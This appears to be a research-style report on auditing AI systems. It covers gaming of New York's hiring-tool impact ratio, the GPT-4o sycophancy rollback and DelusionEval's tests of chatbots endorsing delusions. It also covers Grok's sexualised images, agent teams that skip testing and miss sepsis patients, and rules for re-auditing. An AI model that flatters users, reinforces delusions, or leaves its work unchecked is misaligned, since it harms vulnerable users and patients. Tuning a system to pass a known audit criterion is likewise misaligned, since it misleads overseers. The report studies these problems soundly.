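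The vendor could raise the tool's ratio from 0.85 to 1.00 by selecting six more unqualified women, but a qualified woman's chance of being selected would still be 40 per cent. Replacing the 14 unqualified women already selected with 14 qualified ones would raise that chance to 68 per cent but leave the ratio at 0.85, so someone who watched only the ratio would prefer the first change.

The hidden difference would also be easier to detect. With the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about 1,010 applicants per group to distinguish selection rates of 40 and 34 per cent. The auditor needs only about 20 qualified applicants per group to distinguish chances of 80 and 40 per cent among them, but it is difficult to find out who is qualified.

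### The law in practice

*Null Compliance* examined whether a job seeker could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about an automated tool. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

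These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so the same tool can require an audit at one company and not at another. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study calls it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

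In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

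Misrouted calls matter because the agency relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the City Council that the agency had received few complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

Mayuga added that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test complaints are misdirected and applicants may not know that a tool has assessed them.

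DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. *Null Compliance* describes the agency as lacking the power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive investigations.

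The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but those audits would still use the same ratio.

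### Tuning to a known criterion

People who know how a regulator will measure them can improve the result without improving what the regulator is trying to measure. *Null Compliance* cites a study by DeSouza and Kinney, which found systematic bias in official air quality measurements where local politicians had a say in where the monitors went. Moving a monitor to a cleaner street lowers the official pollution reading without reducing pollution.

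A hiring vendor could do something similar by adjusting its tool until every ratio exceeds 0.8, as with the six extra women in the invented case. An auditor could also try data from several periods and publish the most flattering result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 lets auditors exclude particular periods if they disclose the exclusion, and leaves them to decide how to interpret the evidence.

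Employers can also withhold a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 may help someone sue the employer, and the potential damages can exceed the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation per day. In interviews by Groves and colleagues, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although nobody outside the company knows why. The 9 low ratios among 386 may therefore reflect which audits employers publish more than the tools they use.

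None of this proves that a particular vendor tuned its product to the four-fifths mark. Bias can also survive a sincere attempt to remove it. Bana told Marketplace (*AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*) that Pymetrics actively tries to eliminate bias, yet the researchers still found it. An auditor who suspects tuning could calculate a measure the vendor had no reason to target, such as the impact ratio at the cut-off each employer actually uses.

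### The case for narrow criteria

A narrow criterion gives an inspector something definite to check. The Comptroller's staff could identify potential violations in published audits because the rule specifies what those audits must contain. If the law had only required hiring tools to be "fair", the agency and each employer would first have had to argue about what that meant.

Fixed formulas also let researchers compare tools, as Gerchick and colleagues did with audits by 11 auditors. But 54 per cent of those audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rule requires. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when looking for the highest rate. A vaguer criterion would have left room for more such disagreements.

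Another advantage of the impact ratio is that it doesn't depend on the employer's opinion of who is qualified. Suppose a different tool selects 40 of 50 qualified men, 20 of 50 qualified women, and nobody else. The employer undervalues women and records only 25 of the 50 as qualified, including the 20 whom the tool selected. According to those records, qualified women and qualified men both have an 80 per cent chance of selection. The impact ratio is 0.50, so it still reveals the problem.

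Narrow measures have also exposed harms. Gender Shades used one defined metric, and the companies it named reduced their error rates. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in hiring by applying the four-fifths rule to each position instead of to pooled data, which can satisfy the rule even when individual positions don't.

This defence works best if regulators use the ratio to start investigations but not to rule them out. Under federal practice, a ratio below four-fifths is a reason to look further, and the employer may then have to justify its screening method. But in the hypothetical case with a ratio of 0.85, nobody would look further, and 30 qualified women would lose their chance of an interview. Enforcing the criterion wouldn't help them, because the employer has complied with it.

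That case is a reason not to rely on a single ratio at a single stage, but it isn't a reason to reject fixed criteria in general. A regulator could require impact ratios for each position and each later stage of hiring. Both requirements would be as easy to check as the current one, and employers already have most of the data. In the invented case, the ratio after the interviews would be 0.50. The auditor would then have to find out whether the tool or the interviewers caused the gap, which would still require comparing the applicants' qualifications.

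## Harms that no criterion named in advance

The impact ratio at least measures something related to unfair hiring. An auditor's criteria may include no measure of other harms, either because nobody expected them or because nobody wrote a test for them. OpenAI has described one such case in detail, an update to ChatGPT that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

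GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated the model by rating its answers with several reward signals and training it to produce more answers like those rated highly. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

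The updated model then went through the usual checks. It generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, on subjects from mathematics to personality. The few users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's experts also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery.

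None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the term researchers use for flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the company's Model Spec, its written rules for model behavior, discourages sycophancy. But nobody had turned that rule into a test that a model had to pass before release.

OpenAI weighed good figures against a few testers' unease and released the model. The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A flattering model could therefore do well on both the reward signal and the trial.

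OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Many people could have used the flattering model in the meantime, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. An article called *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT provided.

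OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when testers' impressions were the only evidence. It published the first results in August, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so an improvement on a similar test is unsurprising. In early trials with real users, which are better evidence, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

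Tests for emotional dependency took longer, and OpenAI was still developing them in August. By 27 October, when it published its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and created a set of test conversations about emotional reliance.

### Tests for delusional conversations

Flattery can do more damage when a user is losing touch with reality. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports from June 2025 onwards about people whose delusions grew while they were using chatbots intensively. Some of the conversations preceded psychiatric hospitalisation, suicide or violence, although this doesn't prove that the chatbot was the cause.

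The first purpose-built tests used invented users. Spiral-Bench, the benchmark behind the study by Kirgis and colleagues, appeared in 2025, and every model tested on it reinforced delusions. To test models on what distressed users actually write, Moore and colleagues obtained transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm related to their chatbot use, and selected 589 stretches of conversation of up to 20 messages each.

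For each user message, the researchers gave the model under test the original conversation up to that point and asked it for the next reply. They did not add that reply to the conversation, so every model received the same history. An AI judge checked each reply for 16 behaviours in five categories, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming romantic feelings for the user or discouraging self-harm. In the team's earlier work, this kind of judging matched human annotations 77.9 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

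The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the behaviours in three of the categories:

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Relational | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2 | 67.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6 | 11.1 | under 1 |

Every model did better than the original transcripts in these categories, but that comparison overstates how well they did. The researchers picked the stretches because they contained harmful replies, so almost any new replies would look milder. Compared with the second row, which is a fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 did much better and Grok 4.20 did worse.

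Newer models sometimes did worse. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo gave delusional replies 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An auditor could have noticed the deterioration when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4-turbo if this test had existed then.

The study had only 18 participants, so its results may reflect those people's particular troubles. But when Moore and colleagues left out each participant in turn, the differences they highlight between older and newer models, and between smaller and larger ones, stayed in the same direction. The design also can't show where a conversation would have gone if the tested model had been answering from the start. If the model had pushed back at the third message, for example, the participant might never have sent the twentieth.

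### A ban that followed a scandal

Regulators' lists can lag behind events too. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs.

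The European Union's AI Act has a list of prohibited practices, but it did not originally include making non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, a month before the Grok scandal, did not mention them either. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the ban to March 2026, when the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* calls the ban direct fallout from the scandal. It has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

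The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe a ban on offering systems intended to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general-purpose systems if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An auditor can test whether the output is reproducible. But the adequacy of the safeguards depends partly on the state of the art and on how the provider responds to reported misuse, so it can change after the audit.

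Even a criterion written to address a known harm can miss part of it. The ban covers images of adults only if they are realistic and expose intimate parts or depict sexually explicit activity. A photograph edited to put a woman in a bikini against her will may do neither, although such images were among those that caused the outcry. Other laws may still apply to them.

Auditors who check whether a system produces child sexual abuse material may create illegal images in the process. Under the Regulation's recitals, the ban should not prevent such evaluation where national law provides a defence for it.

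Writing the criterion into law did not immediately stop the practice. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines for applying the ban and will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

### Why a list misses a harm

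Engineers in older industries can often list nearly all the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical risk assessment, which developed around nuclear power and aerospace, assumes that people can broadly identify these failures in advance. The paper argues that this assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly, because such systems have many abilities and operate in open-ended settings.

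Some harms build up over long use. Most test sets consist of single questions or short exchanges, and a model that handles those well may behave differently after several hundred messages. When Moore and colleagues added another 350 messages from the same conversation before the test, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. In a separate analysis, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already given such replies. The extra messages had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

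Other harms fall on people the testers left out. OpenAI's user trial recorded the reactions of ChatGPT's users. A similar trial of Grok's image editing could have found that users were delighted, because it would not have collected ratings from the women in the photographs. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed such risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

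New uses can also emerge after a test list is written. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A test list from 2024 could have matched the product's main uses at the time and still missed this one.

### Harms that arise between agents

Another kind of harm appears only when several systems work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a file system to carry out tasks, with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software.

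The instructions required the software to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

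Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern reversed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An auditor could not have predicted either result from tests of single agents, and would have been badly wrong about sepsis after testing teams only on the news task.

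Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem if the fault lay outside their own part. The gap fell to 3.9 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, found a problem and tried to fix it.

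An AI model identified these behaviours in the agents' records. It had access to each run's outcome before it read the records, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for each finding. The explanation also fitted the news task less well, as the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model there.

Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. The study covered only Claude models, so teams that use other companies' models, or a mixture, may fail in other ways.

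### How people find unlisted harms

Experts can look for trouble without a fixed list. In the GPT-4o case, this was the only check before release that found any sign of a problem, and it took only a few people's time. But an impression that a model seems "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a table of good results. The testers also could not reproduce weeks of use by someone in distress. An audit contract could at least require the auditor to publish such impressions alongside the scores, so that readers can see when they conflict.

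Users collectively try far more things than any group of testers, and their complaints helped OpenAI recognise the problem within about two days of the full release. But users' thumbs-up ratings had probably helped cause the problem, since people who enjoy being flattered will rate the model highly. Complaints can also miss harms, because a person who believes a delusion has no reason to report a chatbot that agrees with them.

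Those affected sometimes collect the evidence themselves, as rival airlines did with the SABRE booking system. But the airlines had staff, a commercial interest, and access to the search results. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern.

Incident databases bring scattered reports together, so that someone can notice the same failure in several products. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects kinds of risk, both observed and possible. Jackson and colleagues note that its entries are numerous and diverse, and that many overlap. An auditor can use either kind of collection to find gaps in a test list, but not to calculate a failure rate, because nobody records the uses in which nothing went wrong. Both also omit harms that nobody has reported or imagined.

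Researchers can also read what systems produced. Moore and colleagues drew on a collection of 391,562 messages and took their 16 behaviours from an earlier study of such transcripts. Because they recruited people who already reported harm, their figures don't measure how common such conversations are among all users.

Grok's images were public, so the number of sexualised ones could be properly estimated. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Because the sample was so large, chance could shift that total by only about 1 per cent. The definition used matters much more. The New York Times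 made a conservative count that included only women and reached a lower figure of 1.8 million. The centre's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample, and chance could put the true figure between about 18,500 and 27,500.

Outsiders could not have made either estimate for images that people created privately in the Grok app. Only the company has a complete record of private conversations, though users can share their own.

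The newest approach is to have AI systems search for odd behaviour, such as the "calculator hacking" that an automated review could have caught before release. Simulated users, as in Spiral-Bench, are much cheaper than recruiting people and can also be used before release. However, Moore and colleagues found that real transcripts were all quite distinctive and shaped by users' personal circumstances, and they doubt that simulations can easily reproduce them. A model searching for odd behaviour also has access only to text, so it can miss a reply that looks polite and ordinary but harms someone because of what that person does next.

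### Whether the lists catch up

A defender of fixed criteria can reply that new criteria get added over time. Each of these cases ended with a new test or rule that applies to later products. Some evidence suggests that this works. OpenAI's sycophancy scores fell after it began to measure and train against the problem, and GPT-5.4 gave far fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o. DelusionEval can't have caused the difference between those two models, because GPT-5.4 already existed when the researchers ran the test, but OpenAI's own work on sycophancy and mental distress may have contributed.

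The delays varied with what people were waiting for:

| Harm | When it became widely visible | First response | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | April 2025 | Rollback began 3 days after release | OpenAI's published scores, about 15 weeks later |
| Chatbots reinforcing delusions | June 2025 | Spiral-Bench, within about 2 months | DelusionEval, about 14 months later |
| Sexualised images by Grok | Late December 2025 | X restricted the feature within about 3 weeks | EU ban applied about 11 months later |

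OpenAI may have used its flattery test internally before it published any scores, so the first delay is an upper estimate. The other delays are probably too short, because they are counted from when the public noticed the harm rather than when it began. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. If its early versions responded to delusional users much as the version tested in DelusionEval did, users had been exposed to such responses for about a year before the first of those press reports.

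Even 15 weeks is nearly twice the eight weeks that gemini-3.7-flash lasted. If versions are replaced at that pace, a new criterion could usually protect only the users of versions released after the one that prompted it.

Adding a test after a harm appears is still worthwhile when the harm recurs. Flattery appeared in both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a test for it will probably remain useful for years. Adding tests helps much less when a harm does most of its damage in the first weeks. Most of Grok's sexualised images in these estimates appeared before any regulator had opened an investigation, and passing a later test can't undo them.

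Adding new tests to an audit works less well for harms that depend on a combination of factors, such as the number of agents and their task. A test for sepsis software that nine Claude agents built would not cover the work of twelve agents, or a different task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that results from one task did not carry over to another. Auditors can add tests for such combinations one at a time, but companies can create new combinations much faster.

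### Applying a new criterion to an old version

When a new criterion appears, people may want to know how earlier versions of a system would have scored on it. Someone harmed in 2025 may need the answer for a lawsuit, and a regulator may want to know whether newer versions do better. An auditor can find out only if someone kept the old model's weights or a record of what it did.

OpenAI's August comparison of how much GPT-5 and GPT-4o flattered people used the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the one it had rolled back in April. The published scores therefore show that GPT-5 flattered people less than a version OpenAI considered acceptable, but they don't show how much more the April version flattered people than that one did. Outsiders can't run the test on the April version, because OpenAI controls the weights and no longer offers the model. OpenAI can't run it either if it has deleted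 the weights.

Weights are the more flexible record because an auditor can ask the old model new questions, but they are not enough to reproduce the old product. When Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o again, it gave far fewer delusional replies than the original transcripts contained, although most of those also came from GPT-4o. They had selected harmful stretches of the transcripts, which explains some of the difference. They also suspect that the original chats involved a system prompt, memories of earlier conversations or a different snapshot of the model, none of which their test reproduced. Nobody can now say how much each contributed. For a later test to be meaningful, the company would have to archive the whole audited product, including its instructions, settings and memory system.

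Logs preserve what users received, so an auditor can apply a new criterion to them without running the model. If New York City added age to its hiring law, an auditor could calculate last year's impact ratios by age from old decisions, provided the vendor had kept the applicants' ages. For a team of agents, the log would have to include their messages and test runs as well as the finished software, or an auditor couldn't tell whether any agent had checked the software.

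Conversation logs contain replies only to what users happened to ask, and they are useful only if they record the model version. In the excerpts that Moore and colleagues selected, they could not identify the model behind 26 per cent of the original replies. To protect privacy, the researchers removed names with software and then by hand, but they could not do this reliably for the much longer histories, so they did not release them. Other researchers therefore can't recheck the evidence in those histories that long conversations make some behaviour worse, or apply a later criterion to the same conversations.

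## Expiry dates, repeat audits and continuous monitoring

An organisation that wants to keep relying on an audit can repeat it on fixed dates, repeat it when something changes, or monitor the system continuously. Researchers have given these choices little attention. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by topic. They counted 105 on how agents behave and only 14 on whether that behaviour, and the evidence for it, holds up over time.

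### Repeating an audit on fixed dates

An audit under New York's hiring law is valid for one year. Under the European Union's AI Act, a certificate from an outside assessment body lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, and at most four years for the other uses the Act classes as high-risk.

A big advantage of auditing on a fixed schedule is that the next audit happens even if nobody has noticed a change. Repeat audits can therefore pick up silent updates, slow drift, and changes in the system's users. The schedule also gives the auditor a regular occasion to reconsider the criteria.

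Infrequent tests are likely to miss faults that come and go. Suppose a fault lasts three days and each test is instantaneous. A yearly test has a 3/365, or 0.8 per cent, chance of falling within those days. A weekly test has a 3/7, or 43 per cent, chance, and a daily test is certain to catch the fault if it is common enough to appear in the sample. Yearly tests do eventually detect a permanent change, but on average six months after it began.

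Testing weekly instead of yearly means running 52 times as many tests. This is practical when a computer sends the questions and grades the answers, but not when the auditor has to find hundreds of qualified applicants from a small group each time. In practice, auditors often repeat the automated tests but rarely repeat those that require recruitment, regardless of which are more important.

### "Substantial modification" in EU law

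The AI Act also ties reassessment to changes in a system. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments that banned nudification apps postponed both dates.

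Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

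A vendor that retrains its hiring tool every quarter could avoid a new assessment each time by describing the retraining in that documentation. If the vendor did not plan the retraining, it needs a new assessment only if the change affects compliance, which it can't know without testing. Testing accuracy on familiar data is not enough, because retrained models can be equally accurate on that data and still treat groups differently, as the six speech models did.

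For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The same company decides whether its change was substantial and, if so, checks the result. A provider that builds on a rented model may not know that the model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that updates by outside model suppliers undermine the assumption that a configuration stays frozen after certification.

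If a system was on the market before the relevant deadline, the Act's high-risk duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities face a separate deadline. This gives vendors some reason to leave an old system unchanged or to describe its updates as minor.

Between assessments, Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring. A provider must follow a written plan and "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies. Under Article 73, the provider must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. This monitoring can detect harms that no test covered if someone complains or the data happen to show them. But the Act requires a system's automatic logs to be kept for a minimum of only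 six months. The EU's nudification ban came about 11 months after the Grok scandal. If a new criterion for hiring tools took that long, a company could lawfully have deleted the older logs the criterion would apply to, unless another law required the company to keep them.

### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

When manufacturers first apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device, they can also ask for permission to change it later, in a request called a predetermined change control plan. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows them to make changes consistent with an authorised plan without a new application.

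The FDA's guidance recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version against acceptance criteria and release it.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

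Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might permit retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could not release a version that finds only 93 per cent. It would need a new application for a version that also looks for tumours, since the guidance limits plans to changes that keep the device within its intended use.

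According to Mirto and colleagues, this guidance is final, while the FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life is still a draft. Even final guidance is only a recommendation. The manufacturer's obligation to stay within the plan comes from the statute and the authorisation.

Both the European and American rules benefit companies that plan changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan before a medical device goes on sale, but a European hiring vendor can write its planned changes into its own documentation without an outside body reviewing them first.

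Planning updates in advance makes them cheaper, and the manufacturer has to test each one. However, the acceptance criteria are set at authorisation. If an update makes the fracture software better for adults but worse for children, and the plan has no separate criterion for children, the update can pass.

### A register of what each result depends on

Both legal triggers apply to the assessment as a whole, but a change rarely affects every finding equally. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that records, for each test result, the exact configuration tested, the date, a review date, an optional expiry date and the events that would void the result. The configuration includes prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards as well as the model.

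The organisation also states in advance how much each result depends on each component. When a component changes, someone classifies the size of the change and looks up the consequence:

| Size of the change | Result depends critically on the component | Component is relevant to the result | Component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
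| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the result still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the result for new decisions until someone repeats the test, although it can support an existing authorisation for a limited time. An invalid result can no longer support new decisions or existing authorisations.

Srivastava works through an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. The claim is that a check on the company's server blocks any refund over the limit, whatever the model tries to do. Before testing, the company decides that the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate must be at most 10 per cent. In 25 forced attempts no such refund goes through, but the upper bound is 13.7 per cent, so the claim stays unresolved. After the company adds an independent authorisation control, a reviewer from outside the team makes 60 attempts. Again none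 succeeds, and the bound falls to 6.0 per cent. (The rule of three would give 5 per cent. Srivastava uses a two-sided interval, which is wider.)

The company may then run a pilot on 5 per cent of customer requests. The permission expires after 30 days, or earlier if an over-limit refund goes through, a monitoring drill fails, or the model, a tool or the authorisation service changes version.

A major model change affects the four test results in the register differently. It voids the refund test result and requires a retest of whether customers can see each other's accounts. The monitoring drill result only needs a review. The result of the drill that measures how fast staff detect a problem remains valid because it doesn't depend on the model. Without a register, an auditor would have to repeat all four tests or guess which ones to skip.

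The grid is reliable only if people label changes accurately. In the example, a patch to the system prompt affects none of the four results. But xAI blamed a few outdated lines of instructions for Grok's 16 hours of antisemitic posts, and a busy engineer could easily have called those lines a patch. Many small patches can also add up to a large change. The register doesn't track this, so Srivastava suggests that organisations set their own cumulative limit.

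The register also cannot respond to a change that nobody enters. If a provider changes a rented model without telling the customer, the customer needs one of the detection methods described earlier to discover the change. Srivastava has not tested the register in a real organisation and says the cost of maintaining such records at scale is unknown.

### Why the most changeable systems are not enough

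An auditor with thousands of systems to check might save money by rechecking those that have changed most often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested that policy on the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents find and use outside tools. Each server in the registry offers tools and has a description of up to 100 characters. Some security scanners screen these descriptions, and a scanner's verdict is out of date once the text changes.

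Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, while it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. The entries looked well suited to selective checking, because about three-quarters never changed and the 5 per cent that changed most often accounted for 61 per cent of all changes.

Bharti then ranked the servers by how often their descriptions had changed in the first 44 or 60 days. The top 5 per cent included only 19 to 22 per cent of the listed servers whose descriptions changed later. That share falls to 9 to 12 per cent if servers that joined after the ranking are counted.

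Past changes did help predict later ones. Of the servers whose descriptions changed in the first half of the period, 13.8 per cent changed again in the second half, compared with 2.8 per cent of the others. But only about 5 per cent of servers had already changed when Bharti made the first ranking. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 servers, about 7 of the 50 with earlier changes would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change for the first time. Rechecking only those 50 would therefore catch about a fifth of the changes, because servers without earlier changes are far more numerous.

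The same unevenness can mislead an auditor who schedules repeat audits using the average rate of change. On a typical day, 1.5 per cent of entries changed in some way. If the changes had been spread randomly across servers, 36 per cent of servers would have changed within 30 days. Only 12 per cent did, because the same servers kept changing.

Bharti recommends comparing hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any edit produces a different one. A scanner that stored the hash of each description could rescreen a server as soon as the hash changed. At the end of the study, this would have required about 39 rescreenings a day. Bharti also suggests regular sweeps of the whole registry as a backstop. A monthly sweep requires about 630 rescreenings a day, and a weekly one about 2,700.

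An expiry date alone can miss most outdated verdicts, as it did in Bharti's own scanner. Of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts, 747 referred to descriptions that the registry no longer published, and only 13 of those had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 had been out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Bharti has not released the verdicts, so nobody else can check these figures.

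Even a perfect hash check covers only the text of the tool descriptions. A server's owner can change what the tools do without changing their descriptions, and the study did not observe the tools themselves. Customers of a closed model cannot check a hash of the model at all, because they do not have its weights.

### Continuous assessment, step by step

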